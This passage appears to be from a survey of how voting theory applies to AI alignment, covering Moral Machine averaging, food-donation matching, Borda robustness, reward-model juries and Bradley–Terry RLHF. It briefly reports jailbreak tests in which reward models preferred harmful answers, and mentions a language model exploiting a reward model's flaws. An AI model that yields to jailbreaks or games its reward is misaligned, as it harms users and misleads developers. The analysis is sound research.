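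Each stakeholder then compares pairs of recipients, and developers fit that person's model to the answers. In the simplest kind of model, person i has one weight for each feature. If β_i stands for the list of weights, the value of recipient x to that person is the weighted sum of its features, β_i · x. The Bradley–Terry formula can turn differences in value into choice probabilities, and so can the very similar Thurstone–Mosteller model:

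$$P(x \succ z) = \Phi(\beta_i \cdot x - \beta_i \cdot z)$$

Here Φ(t) is the chance that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below t. Developers choose the weights that make the person's actual answers most probable.

A person's weights determine a score for every recipient in the new case, including those the person has never compared. For example, a donor with weights of −0.3 per kilometre, 0.2 per point of need and 0.1 per week gives the pantry a score of −0.6 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.1. The other two voters are a charity worker who cares mostly about need (weights −0.1, 0.4 and 0.05) and a volunteer driver who cares mostly about distance (−0.5, 0.1 and 0).

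| Voter | Pantry | Shelter | School | Predicted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.30 | school, pantry, shelter |
| Charity worker | 1.05 | 2.90 | 1.90 | shelter, school, pantry |
| Driver | −0.70 | −3.10 | −2.00 | pantry, school, shelter |

The last step is to apply a voting rule to the predicted rankings. Borda's rule gives the school four points, the pantry three and the shelter two. The school also beats each rival by two votes to one, so it also wins under the Copeland and Kemeny rules.

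Developers can change the voting step without changing the others. They could switch voting rules, halve the weight of drivers' votes or remove someone who wants to leave, then rerun old cases to see which decisions would have changed. A stakeholder who dislikes a decision can see how each stakeholder was predicted to vote. Such an explicit vote is unusual in machine learning. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) observes that conflicting preferences are usually combined implicitly or not at all.

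### The Moral Machine and the averaging shortcut

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed this procedure and tried it on data from Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Each session had 13 of these dilemmas. The researchers described each outcome by 23 features, including whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and how many there were of each type, such as children, doctors and dogs. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people and fitted a separate Thurstone–Mosteller model to each person's choices.

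A car about to crash can't run 1.3 million models, so the researchers added a step between fitting and voting. They averaged everyone's weights to make a single summary model, and the car would choose the option that this model scored highest.

Averaging the stakeholders' weights can give a different result from a vote. In the donation example, the average weights are −0.3, 0.233 and 0.05, which give the pantry a score of 0.15, the school 0.07 and the shelter −0.20. The pantry now wins, although two of the three people prefer the school. The driver's model scores the pantry 1.3 higher than the school, which is more than the school's leads of 0.2 and 0.85 in the other two models combined.

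Noothigattu and colleagues justified the shortcut with a property called swap-dominance. Option a swap-dominates option b if every ranking that places a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with the two exchanged. This condition is demanding, but they proved that in a Thurstone–Mosteller model, the option with the highest average value swap-dominates all the others. That option therefore wins or ties for first place under every rule that satisfies anonymity and neutrality and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking. Plurality, Borda and Copeland all qualify, so developers don't have to choose between them once they have a summary model.

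The theorem applies only to the summary model, however, not to the population behind it. In a summary model, every ranking is a noisy copy of one set of scores, which need not be true of a real profile. Among the hundred stakeholders who ranked the dispatcher's three policies, 35 rank b, c, a and nobody ranks a, c, b, so a does not swap-dominate b. Nor does b swap-dominate a, because 40 rank a, b, c and nobody ranks b, a, c. In the other two pairs, neither policy swap-dominates the other. The rules disagreed on that profile because the stakeholders' preferences conflicted, and averaging makes the rules agree by removing that conflict before the vote.

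In return, developers get consistent decisions. With the dispatcher's three policies, withdrawing the losing policy c changed Borda's winner from b to a. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that this cannot happen when Borda or Copeland is applied to a Thurstone–Mosteller summary, which gives each option a single score that does not depend on which others are available.

Averaging the individual models into one summary model changed few decisions compared with a Borda count over the individual models. On 3,000 test dilemmas, the two methods chose the same option 98.2 per cent of the time with two options, and 95.1 per cent with ten. This agreement doesn't show that the individual models were right, because nobody knew how 1.3 million people would have voted on a new dilemma. In simulations with 20 voters, five options and ten features, models fitted to 30 answers per person produced the correct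 winner 84.3 per cent of the time, and models fitted to 100 answers did so 92.4 per cent of the time. With 20 features and 30 answers, the figure was 74.6 per cent. Moral Machine participants gave about 14 answers each, for 23 features. Noothigattu and colleagues describe later work by Kim and colleagues that predicted people's choices better by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, so that each person's model can also use other people's answers.

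Noothigattu and colleagues called their implementation a proof of concept, to be used only after every technical and legal way of settling the dilemma had failed. They also questioned whether some of its features, such as a victim's gender or profession, should count at all. Its influence has been on research, where other groups repeated the questions with Swiss car customers, added privacy protection and compared ways of combining the answers.

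### What averaging does to a minority

Suppose that outcomes have one feature, 55 per cent of people give it a weight of +1, and 45 per cent give it a weight of −1. The mean weight is +0.1, so a system that follows the average will side with the 55 per cent in every case. It would make the same decisions if the 45 per cent had not taken part.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied this effect with two groups whose members all agree among themselves. Each group has a list of weights, which one can picture as an arrow of length one. If the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, the share of cases on which the groups disagree is the angle between their arrows divided by 180 degrees. The average arrow lies between the two, closer to the majority's. The minority wins a contested case when the average agrees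 with it, so

$$\text{minority's share of contested cases} = \frac{\text{angle between the majority's arrow and the average}}{\text{angle between the two groups' arrows}}$$

For a minority of 40 per cent, this gives the following results.

| Cases on which the groups disagree | Contested cases the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 50% | 37% |
| 83% | 26% |
| 94% | 11% |
| 100% | 0% |

The minority always gets less than its 40 per cent share, and it gets the least when the groups disagree most. Feffer and colleagues also prove that if both groups misreport their weights tactically, the majority wins every disputed case in any stable outcome.

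Defenders of averaging can reply that an ordinary vote is harsher on the minority. If there are two options and the members of each group agree with one another, a majority vote on each case means that the 40 per cent lose every case on which the groups disagree, whatever the angle. Borda's rule has the same result because it is equivalent to majority rule when there are only two options. Averaging lets the minority win some of the disputed cases that matter little to the majority. Feffer and colleagues find that a popular alternative, taking the median of each weight instead of the mean, removes the incentive to misreport in their setting but also means that the majority always wins. Their analysis therefore gives no reason to replace averaging with a simple majority vote.

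Feffer and colleagues assume two united blocs to isolate the effect of averaging. They accept that real populations are more varied, but argue that variety within the groups would not make the problem disappear. The close match between averaging and Borda on the Moral Machine data does not settle the matter, because both methods could fail to reflect the same minority's preferences.

Their model gives every arrow the same length, but in fitted models weights vary in size as well as direction, and people with larger weights have more influence on the average. If the 45 per cent in the one-feature example had a weight of −2, the mean would be −0.35 and the smaller group would win every case. Large weights may reflect strong feelings, but they may also reflect consistent answers or too little data. With 14 answers and 23 weights, some set of weights will usually reproduce all of a person's answers,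 and doubling those weights makes the answers even more probable under the model. Unless developers penalise large weights, fitting can keep increasing them without limit.

Feffer and colleagues discuss a rule that follows the preference of a randomly drawn stakeholder. Under this rule, a 40 per cent minority wins 40 per cent of contested cases on average, and nobody gains by lying. They also report the long-standing objection that it leaves too much to chance for momentous decisions. As a middle course, Noothigattu and colleagues suggested summarising the population with a handful of models instead of one, but left open how to combine those models into a decision. Welfare objectives designed to protect minorities are another possibility.

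### Kidney exchange without a vote

Rachel Freedman and colleagues used a different method in a study of kidney exchange, published in full in 2020. Patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them can swap donors, and a program searches for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Several sets often tie. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, Freedman's team asked 289 workers on Mechanical Turk to compare eight simplified types of patient, and fitted one weight to each type. In this model, the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers one type to another is the first type's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. The program breaks ties by choosing the set whose patients have the highest total weight.

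This method does not model stakeholders individually or hold a vote. It also treats the weights as measures of how much good each choice does, which Noothigattu and colleagues point out they may not be. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90 per cent of the time, the weights are 9 and 1, but treating the young patient may not do nine times as much good.

The choice of scale can change who gets a kidney. Suppose a middle-aged patient has a weight of 4.5, and the program must choose between treating one young and one old patient or treating two middle-aged ones. The totals are 9 + 1 = 10 and 2 × 4.5 = 9, so it treats the young and the old patient. But the Bradley–Terry scores behind these weights are their logarithms, which are 2.20 for the young patient, 1.50 for a middle-aged one and 0 for the old one. On that scale the totals are 2.20 and 3.01, so the program would treat the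 two middle-aged patients. Both scales fit the workers' answers equally well.

Noothigattu and colleagues consider the study a convincing proof of concept. Its safest feature is probably the narrow role it gives public opinion, since the weights can never reduce the number of transplants.

### Food donations, with the voters kept separate

The donation dispatcher has a real counterpart at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that moves surplus food from donors to organisations such as food pantries. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University began working with the charity in 2017, and *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes the project. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Kahng and colleagues, who worked on the same project, report that each voter compared roughly 100 pairs of recipients described by seven features, such as travel distance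 and the date of the last donation. The fitted models predicted about 90 per cent of people's pairwise choices correctly.

The researchers did not need to average the models because there were so few voters and no emergency. For each donation, the program predicts how every voter would rank hundreds of possible recipients and combines the rankings with Borda's rule. The stakeholders themselves decided how much weight each of the four groups should have. Someone who clicks on a recommended recipient sees its average position in each group's predicted rankings, along with the features on which it stands out, such as being eighth closest. The program's explanation therefore includes the same average positions that, together with the group weights, determine the recipient's Borda score.

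Participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs, and *WeBuildAI* reports that taking part in the design made the process fairer. By 2019 the researchers had built a working matching system and chosen Borda's rule for it.

The result of even a well-run vote depends on who wrote the list of options and features. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) uses the example of a student assignment algorithm to argue that aggregating individual preferences is not enough for democratic control. A food pantry that wants the charity to buy more vans cannot express this by comparing recipients.

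### Which rules survive prediction errors

If the models get one choice in ten wrong, will the predicted vote have the same result as a real one? Kahng and colleagues set out to find rules for which it usually does. They assume that each voter i has a true ranking and that the model produces a noisy copy of it. The chance of any particular copy falls with the number of pairs d that it puts in the wrong order:

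$$P(\text{predicted ranking}) \propto \varphi^{d}$$

This is the Mallows model. Its predictions are almost perfect when φ is close to 0 and random when φ is 1. The model correctly orders two adjacent options in a person's true ranking with probability 1/(1 + φ), so 90 per cent accuracy on such pairs means φ = 1/9.

A much worse model can also reach 90 per cent accuracy. If the test pairs were typically ten places apart in people's rankings, φ would be about 0.72, and the model would order adjacent alternatives correctly only 58 per cent of the time. Kahng and colleagues' theorem therefore includes κ, the distance between test pairs.

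They prove that Borda's rule is robust to these errors. Choose any ε above zero. There is then a constant T, which depends only on ε and the models' accuracy, such that if two alternatives' average Borda scores differ by at least 2Tκ log κ, the predicted vote ranks them correctly with probability at least

$$1 - \varepsilon^{n}$$

where n is the number of voters. With ε = ½ and 30 voters, the chance of a mistake is below one in a billion. The catch is the size of the required lead, since the theorem does not give a value for T.

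Pairwise majority consistent rules, such as Copeland and Kemeny, have no such guarantee. Kahng and colleagues prove that, for any level of noise and three or more alternatives, these rules will almost certainly return the wrong ranking for some profiles with large majorities on every pair, given enough voters. Following their construction, suppose that 520 of 1,000 voters rank a, b, c and the other 480 rank b, c, a, and that the models order neighbouring alternatives correctly 90 per cent of the time. The models then order alternatives two places apart correctly 97.9 per cent of the time.

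| Contest | True votes | Expected predicted votes |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 520 to 480 | 478 to 522 |
| a against c | 520 to 480 | 557 to 443 |
| b against c | 1,000 to 0 | 900 to 100 |

The true majority ranking is a, b, c, but the predicted one is b, a, c. Every pairwise majority consistent rule makes this mistake more than 99 per cent of the time, and adding voters in the same proportions makes it even more likely. The errors don't cancel out, because the models make more of them on voters who prefer a to b. These 520 people rank a directly above b, so the models get 52 of their votes wrong. The other 480 rank b two places above a, so the models get only about ten of their votes wrong.

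Borda's rule scores alternatives by their position in each ranking, so mistakenly swapping two neighbours changes each one's score by one point. A preference that spans several positions counts for more and is harder to mispredict. In the example, the true Borda scores are 1,040 for a, 1,480 for b and 480 for c. The expected predicted scores are 1,035, 1,422 and 543, which give the same ranking.

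But Borda put b first all along, even though 520 of the 1,000 people prefer a. The theorem compares a rule's result on predicted rankings with its result on true ones. This comparison doesn't show whether the result is good, since a program that ignored the votes and listed recipients alphabetically would also be perfectly robust in this sense. The theorem is therefore a weak argument for Borda to people who think the Condorcet winner should win, though it is a strong one to those who would accept Borda's result in a real vote.

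The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a narrow lead will hold. In the vote on the dispatcher's three policies, b beat a by 110 points to 105. With the same 90 per cent accuracy on neighbours, a would tie or beat b more than a quarter of the time.

Kahng and colleagues also simulated 100 voters ranking 40 alternatives. Borda made no mistakes when voters' rankings clustered around a single order and φ was 0.3 or less. At higher φ, mistakes became rare as the gap between two alternatives' scores grew, and the pattern was similar when voters split into opposing camps. The simulations did not include Copeland or Kemeny, so they don't show how often majority-based rules make mistakes on ordinary profiles.

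The proof also assumes that errors in different voters' models are independent, which seems doubtful when every model uses the same features. If everyone cares whether a recipient of donated milk has a refrigerator, but the seven features omit this, all the models will err in the same direction and no voting rule will correct the error.

### Juries of reward models for language models

A language model's response doesn't come with a short list of features, such as the distance and delivery record of a recipient organisation. Training a complete reward model for each annotator would take far more answers than most people give. In 2025 several research groups worked on low-rank reward modelling, which needs fewer answers from each person. One shared network gives each response a small number of scores, and each person has one weight for each score. Developers fit the network and everybody's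 weights together, using comparisons labelled with the person who made them. To add a person later, they fit only that person's weights, and ten comparisons were enough in one study.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) combines this method with an explicit vote. The language model writes several candidate responses to a prompt, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one the user sees. Doubling all of a juror's weights leaves that juror's ranking unchanged, so larger weights give a juror no extra influence, unlike in averaging.

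Freedman prefers instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and passes those votes to each juror's next choice. She chose it because language models tend to produce clones, which are nearly identical responses. Suppose 60 of 100 jurors want a cautious answer and 40 want a blunt one, but the model has written two cautious answers that differ by a few words. If the 60 split 31 to 29 between them, the blunt answer wins a plurality vote with 40. Under instant runoff, the answer with 29 votes is eliminated, its votes pass to the other cautious answer, and that answer wins 60 to 40.

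Developers can also update the jury as people's values change. They periodically ask new people a small set of questions, fit weights to their answers and remove the oldest jurors, while keeping the shared network fixed. If the population's preferences shift by at most δ between rounds and the jury covers the last ω rounds, Freedman proves that outdated jurors add at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the distance between the jury's preferences and the public's. For five rounds, this bound is 2δ. A shorter window reduces this error but leaves fewer jurors, so the jury represents the population less accurately.

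Freedman tested the idea on simulated annotators from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Their preferences depended on six moral concerns from a psychological questionnaire, such as care, loyalty and purity, and she set typical weights for each century by hand. Three-quarters of the sixteenth-century group, for instance, were traditionalists who heavily weighted authority and purity. Models fitted to the annotators' comparisons correctly ordered 86 to 91 per cent of response pairs, depending on the century.

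Juries of 30 then voted on responses to three questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Freedman drew each jury 200 times. When all the jurors came from one century, the four voting rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. When juries drew equally from the three centuries, the rules agreed on only one of the three questions. The table gives the number of the response that won most often with mixed juries, and the share of draws in which it won.

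| Question | Plurality | Instant runoff | Copeland | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 6 (55%) | 6 (67%) | 8 (66%) | 8 (66%) |
| Marriage | 4 (47%) | 4 (41%) | 6 (80%) | 6 (70%) |
| Witchcraft | 3 (63%) | 3 (88%) | 3 (81%) | 3 (93%) |

So the choice of rule matters most when the jurors disagree most. The winner also depends on which jurors are drawn. On marriage, instant runoff's most frequent winner lost in 59 per cent of the draws, although every jury had the same mix of centuries. Larger juries would reduce this variation but would require scoring every candidate response more times.

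Accuracy of 86 to 91 per cent is close to that of the food-donation models, so the work of Kahng and colleagues applies here too. Copeland is one of the rules that can give the wrong result because of such errors, even when majorities are large. Kahng and colleagues' guarantee for Borda does not cover instant runoff, which eliminates candidates one at a time and so can be sensitive to a few mispredicted first places. Freedman chose instant runoff for its resistance to clones, which may therefore conflict with resistance to prediction error.

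Freedman also expects a varied jury to be harder for a language model to exploit than a single reward model, because a response that exploits one juror's flaws still needs the other jurors' votes, but she did not test this. Her experiment supplied the six concerns and each response's score on them directly, whereas a real system would have to learn its shared scores from text and real people's answers. She says the experiment is enough to illustrate the method, but not to show when, or how much, the choice of voting rule matters in general.

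## Fitting one score to everyone's pooled comparisons

Developers of language models usually fit one Bradley–Terry reward model to everyone's pooled comparisons, since juries of personal reward models are still experimental. With complete data and no restriction on the scores, the pooled fit ranks responses in the same order as Borda's rule.

### The loss and the policy step

Write y⁺ for the response an annotator preferred and y⁻ for the one they turned down. Developers choose the reward function r that minimises the loss

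$$L(r)=\sum \ln\left(1+e^{-(r(y^+)-r(y^-))}\right)$$

with one term for each comparison. A comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the preferred response leads by two points, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the preferred response trails by two. The total is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the annotators' answers, so the scores with the lowest loss are those that make the answers most probable. When annotators disagree about a pair, some terms favour a wider gap and others a narrower one, and the best fit lies in between.

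The developers then look for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The first part is the average score of the responses that the policy produces. The second is the penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A larger β makes the penalty weaker. Halpern and colleagues give the exact solution for the case in which the developers can choose any policy at all:

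$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Each response's probability grows or shrinks by a factor that depends on its score. With β = 10, a lead of 0.3 points multiplies the odds of one response over another by about 20, so small errors in the scores can cause large errors in the system's behaviour.

Training the policy by direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead does not change the voting rule. Shirali and colleagues show that with enough data, the factor by which DPO multiplies each response's probability also follows the Borda order.

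### Why the fitted scores follow Borda's rule

The proof assumes an idealised case with one prompt and a finite list of responses, where annotators compare every pair equally often. It also assumes enough comparisons that the share preferring y to z in the data equals the share in the population, P(y ≻ z). Each response has its own score, which can take any value regardless of the other scores.

Take one response y and one opponent z. If σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the Bradley–Terry curve, the comparisons between them add

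$$-P(y\succ z)\ln\sigma(r(y)-r(z))-P(z\succ y)\ln\sigma(r(z)-r(y))$$

to the loss. As r(y) rises, this quantity changes at the rate

$$\sigma(r(y)-r(z))-P(y\succ z)$$

which is the predicted share for y minus the actual share. At the minimum, the rates for all of y's opponents must add up to zero, and therefore

$$\sum_{z\neq y}\sigma(r(y)-r(z))=\sum_{z\neq y}P(y\succ z)$$

The right-hand side is y's Borda score, the sum of its shares against every other response. The fitted model always predicts this total correctly for each response, even though its predictions for individual contests can be wrong.

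It remains to show that a higher total means a higher score. Add ½ to both sides, as if y had also met itself and tied. The left-hand side is now f(r(y)), where

$$f(t)=\sum_{\text{all }z}\sigma(t-r(z))$$

Because this sum runs over the whole list, f is the same function for every response. Every term increases with t, so f does too. One response therefore has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher fitted score.

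The argument assumes that the loss has a minimum. It has no minimum if everyone prefers one response to all the others, because the loss keeps falling as that response's score rises. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, therefore add a penalty of (λ/2) times the sum of the squared scores. This adds a multiple of r(y) to f(r(y)) in the condition above. The sum still increases with r(y), so the order of the responses stays the same.

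Halpern and colleagues trace the equation between predicted and actual totals to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. All of them assumed that the results came from a Bradley–Terry model, in which players have true strengths and ranking them by wins recovers the order of those strengths. Halpern and colleagues credit the version closest to the one above to *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009). Siththaranjan and colleagues later restated it for RLHF with annotators whose values differ.

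### Five annotators

Suppose three annotators rank three responses a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. Response a beats both b and c by 3 to 2, so it is the Condorcet winner, and it is also the first choice of most annotators. But b beats c by 5 to 0, which gives b the highest Borda score, with 7 points to 6 for a and 2 for c.

If we set c's score at zero, the fitted scores are about 1.24 for a and 1.55 for b, so b comes first.

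| Contest | Annotators | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| a preferred to b | 60% | 42% |
| a preferred to c | 60% | 78% |
| b preferred to c | 100% | 82% |

Every prediction is wrong by about 18 percentage points, but the totals are right: response a's total is 60 + 60 = 120 in the data and 42 + 78 = 120 in the model. More answers in the same proportions would not change the scores, so a fit that stabilizes as data accumulate can still have this fault. Developers can detect it by comparing predicted and actual shares for each pair, provided several people judged the same pair.

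Whether b's victory is a fault depends on whether one accepts the Condorcet principle or prefers a response that, like b, nobody ranks last. Either way, the developers never decided to overrule the majority.

Policy training makes the choice much starker. If the starting policy produces the three responses equally often and β = 10, the trained policy produces b about 95 per cent of the time and a about 5 per cent. But b may not become the most common response if β is smaller and the starting policy favours another response. For example, if the starting policy produces a 80 per cent of the time and the other two 10 per cent each, then with β = 1 the trained policy produces a 83 per cent of the time and b 14 per cent. The probability of b still rises proportionally far more than that of a, because the Borda order determines which responses gain most relative to their starting probabilities.

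### Replacing the labels with majority votes

Halpern and colleagues note that if developers replace several people's labels on a pair with the majority's answer before fitting, the result is the Copeland rule. This follows from the proof above, because each response then has a share of 1 in every contest it wins and 0 in every contest it loses, so its total is the number of majority contests it wins.

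In the five-annotator case, the labels now record that a beats b, a beats c and b beats c, with no labels to the contrary, so the totals are 2, 1 and 0 and a comes first. These labels have no best fit without a penalty, because widening the gaps between scores always lowers the loss. With one label per pair, a penalty of λ = 0.1 gives scores of 1.76, 0 and −1.76, and λ = 0.01 gives 3.39, 0 and −3.39. The policy step depends on the size of these gaps, which is set by an engineer's choice of λ even though the order comes from the annotators.

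With majority labels, the three food-donation policies tie, as they do under Copeland. Their fitted scores are therefore equal, so training would not change the dispatcher's policy.

The result depends on how many people label each pair. Suppose a large population has the same preferences as the five annotators, in the same proportions, and a fresh panel drawn from it labels each pair by majority vote. A single annotator prefers a to b 60 per cent of the time, a panel of three about 65 per cent, and a panel of five about 68 per cent. The same figures apply to a against c, while b always beats c. Because a overtakes b only when the figure exceeds two-thirds, b still comes first with panels of three, but a comes first with panels of five. A manager who changes the panel size to improve label quality may therefore also change which response wins.

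### Which pairs the annotators compare

The proof assumed that annotators compare every pair equally often, but developers usually draw both responses from a language model, which produces some kinds of response far more often than others. Halpern and colleagues' version of the theorem shows that if developers draw both responses independently from the same distribution, the fitted scores follow a weighted Borda score, in which a win over a common response counts for more than a win over a rare one.

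The five-annotator case has a simple threshold. Response b outranks a only because of its unanimous win over c, so its position depends on how often c appears. If w is the share of sampled responses that are c, then b's weighted score minus a's is

$$0.5w-0.1$$

Response b comes first if c makes up more than a fifth of the sample, and a comes first if c makes up less. The order can change this way without any annotator changing an answer, and even unlimited data would not prevent it.

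Shirali and colleagues construct a case in which an even smaller shift matters. Two equally common types of user choose between three responses according to the Bradley–Terry model, with the scores below.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |

If the first two responses are equally common in the sample, the second ranks highest when the third makes up 2 per cent of the sample, but the first ranks highest when the third makes up 4 per cent. The first two are almost tied when compared directly, with 50.2 per cent preferring the second, so their order depends on how each compares with the rarely sampled third response.

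Shirali and colleagues also looked for the effect in public opinion. The Pew Research Center asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four possible answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers estimated how strongly Republicans, Democrats and others favoured each answer, and calculated Borda scores. When all four answers appeared equally often as opponents, the third answer scored highest, although it was only the second or third preference of each group. A moderate change in how often each answer appeared as an opponent gave a different answer the highest score. This is weaker evidence than a set of real comparisons, because each respondent picked one answer about themselves and the researchers inferred the comparisons from a model. It does show that ordinary divisions of opinion can be close enough for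 the mix of comparisons to change which answer wins.

If some pairs are never compared, the fitted ranking can differ from the Borda ranking. In the food-donation example, majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. If annotators compare only two of these pairs, the fitted model can match both results exactly, and it predicts the third by adding the two score differences.

| Pairs compared | Fitted order |
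|---|---|
| a with b, b with c | a, b, c |
| b with c, c with a | b, c, a |
| c with a, a with b | c, a, b |

Any of the three policies can come first, depending on which pair nobody asked about. In each case the model fits its data perfectly, so comparing predicted with actual shares would reveal the problem only if someone collected data on the missing pair.

Dai and Fleisig point out that missing comparisons are normal in training data, since only a few evaluators judge any given response. If the same pairs recur, developers can weight the answers so that every pair counts equally, but this relies heavily on the few answers for rare pairs. When every response is new, developers have to decide which responses count as the same kind before they can weight the answers this way.

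### Hidden context

The pooled data omit the annotators' names and also what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which is anything that affects an annotator's answer but is not an input to the reward model. This includes the annotator's values, mood and random mistakes, and the instructions they were following.

Their example is a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Its developers ask users whether they like responses that mention the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Most of the chatbot's users come from richer families and would rather read about something else. Income is not an input to the reward model, so the model gives these responses a low score for everyone, including the students who need the grant to afford college.

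Hidden context is not always harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the fitted scores still rank responses by average utility if hidden context adds independent variation of the same kind to every response, as ordinary carelessness might. Problems arise when some responses divide people much more than others, a difference that a single score can't represent.

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a spread of possible scores. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ(y) and a standard deviation s(y), and the chance that an annotator prefers y to z is

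$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(z)}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(z)^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the normal curve from the Thurstone–Mosteller model. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual answers. In the other version, called categorical, the model assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. It then calculates the chance that a score drawn for y exceeds one drawn for z, counting ties as half.

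Suppose y's mean is one point above z's. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92 per cent of answers favour y, and if both are 2, it predicts 64 per cent. A lead of only a quarter of a point with standard deviations of 0.5 also gives 64 per cent, so we can't tell from one pair whether people disagree or the responses are nearly equal. The fit can separate these cases when each response is compared with many others, because a divisive response loses to low-scoring responses and beats high-scoring ones more often than its mean alone would suggest.

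Siththaranjan and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data. The alternatives were numbers between 0 and 1. Those below 0.8 had a utility equal to the number itself, and those above had either double that utility or none, depending on a coin toss the model could not observe. An alternative at 0.9 had a higher average utility than one at 0.7, but it won only 50 per cent of its comparisons, while the one at 0.7 won 80 per cent, so the ordinary fit ranked it lower. The distributional model correctly predicted a wide spread of utilities for alternatives above 0.8 and a narrow spread for those below.

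For a realistic test, they used comparisons of chatbot responses published by Anthropic. Annotators had judged half the pairs by which response was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. The researchers pooled the halves without telling the model which was which. They then measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between responses:

$$r^2=\frac{\text{variance of the means}}{\text{variance of the means}+\text{average of the squared spreads}}$$

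A value near 1 means that hidden context matters little.

| Training data | r², mean and spread | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, pooled | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² was clearly lower on the pooled data. But 0.53 was the value for mixed data in one version and for unmixed data in the other, so no fixed threshold separates a divided dataset from an undivided one. Siththaranjan and colleagues could interpret the pooled value because they could compare it with the values for the two halves. Developers who do not know what divides their annotators cannot make that comparison. The conflict detected in this test was also between two sets of instructions, and it was probably sharper than most conflicts between people following the same instructions.

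The spreads are also limited because the model draws the scores of y and z independently, although the same person judges both. Suppose half the annotators want short summaries and half want long ones, and two short summaries are identical except for a spelling mistake in one. Everyone would choose the correct one, but a model that gives both summaries wide spreads predicts a nearly even split. The spread for each response therefore can't show which responses the same people like. It also mixes lasting disagreement with inconsistency, because random mistakes are hidden context too.

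Developers can use the spreads in training as well as for diagnosis. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response by the first percentile of its predicted distribution, a level that 99 per cent of the predicted scores exceed. In the version that predicts a mean and a spread, this is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. They tested this score on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, by counting how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one.

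| Model trained on the pooled data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, scored by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes entirely from the cautious scoring, since both distributional models did worse than the ordinary one when scored by their means. Cautious scoring also lowered accuracy in judging helpfulness by about two percentage points. The researchers tested only how the reward models ranked existing answers and did not train a chatbot on the new scores.

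Scoring by the first percentile is also a new and strict aggregation rule, which comes close to giving a veto to whoever likes a response least. That is attractive when the objectors are judging whether an answer is dangerous, but less so on a contested political question, where any substantive answer has determined opponents and the rule would favour answers that say very little.

### Clones

Clones are common because a language model with one main answer to a prompt will phrase it in dozens of slightly different ways. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but near-copies are harder to remove. They distort the fit because each one adds another comparison to every response's Borda score.

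Suppose the charity with the food-donation dispatcher adds a policy a′ that is almost the same as a, and all 100 stakeholders rank it just below a. Before the addition, b beat a by 110 points to 105. With four policies, a first place is worth three points, and a now gets 205 points, b and c get 145 each, and a′ gets 105. Nobody has changed their mind about a, b or c, but a now wins because it gains 100 points from being ranked above a′.

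The stakeholders don't have to be unanimous about a and a′. If they were evenly divided between the two, a and a′ would have 155 points each, and b and c would still have 145 each. But adding a near-copy of a policy doesn't always help that policy. If the charity instead adds a near-copy of b and stakeholders are evenly divided between the two copies, a gets 170 points, each copy of b gets 160, and c gets 110. A majority prefers a to b, so each extra copy of b gives a another comfortable win. Adding a near-copy of either leading policy is therefore enough to stop b from winning.

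Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, turn this concern into an axiom for reward models. It requires a distance between responses. They represent each response by a list of numbers, called an embedding, which a language model calculates so that similar texts have similar numbers, and they use the ordinary straight-line distance between the lists. Let r be the scores fitted before the addition of a new response y′, and r′ the scores fitted afterwards. A method is robust to approximate clones if for every δ > 0 there is an ε > 0 such that, whenever y′ lies within ε of some existing response y,

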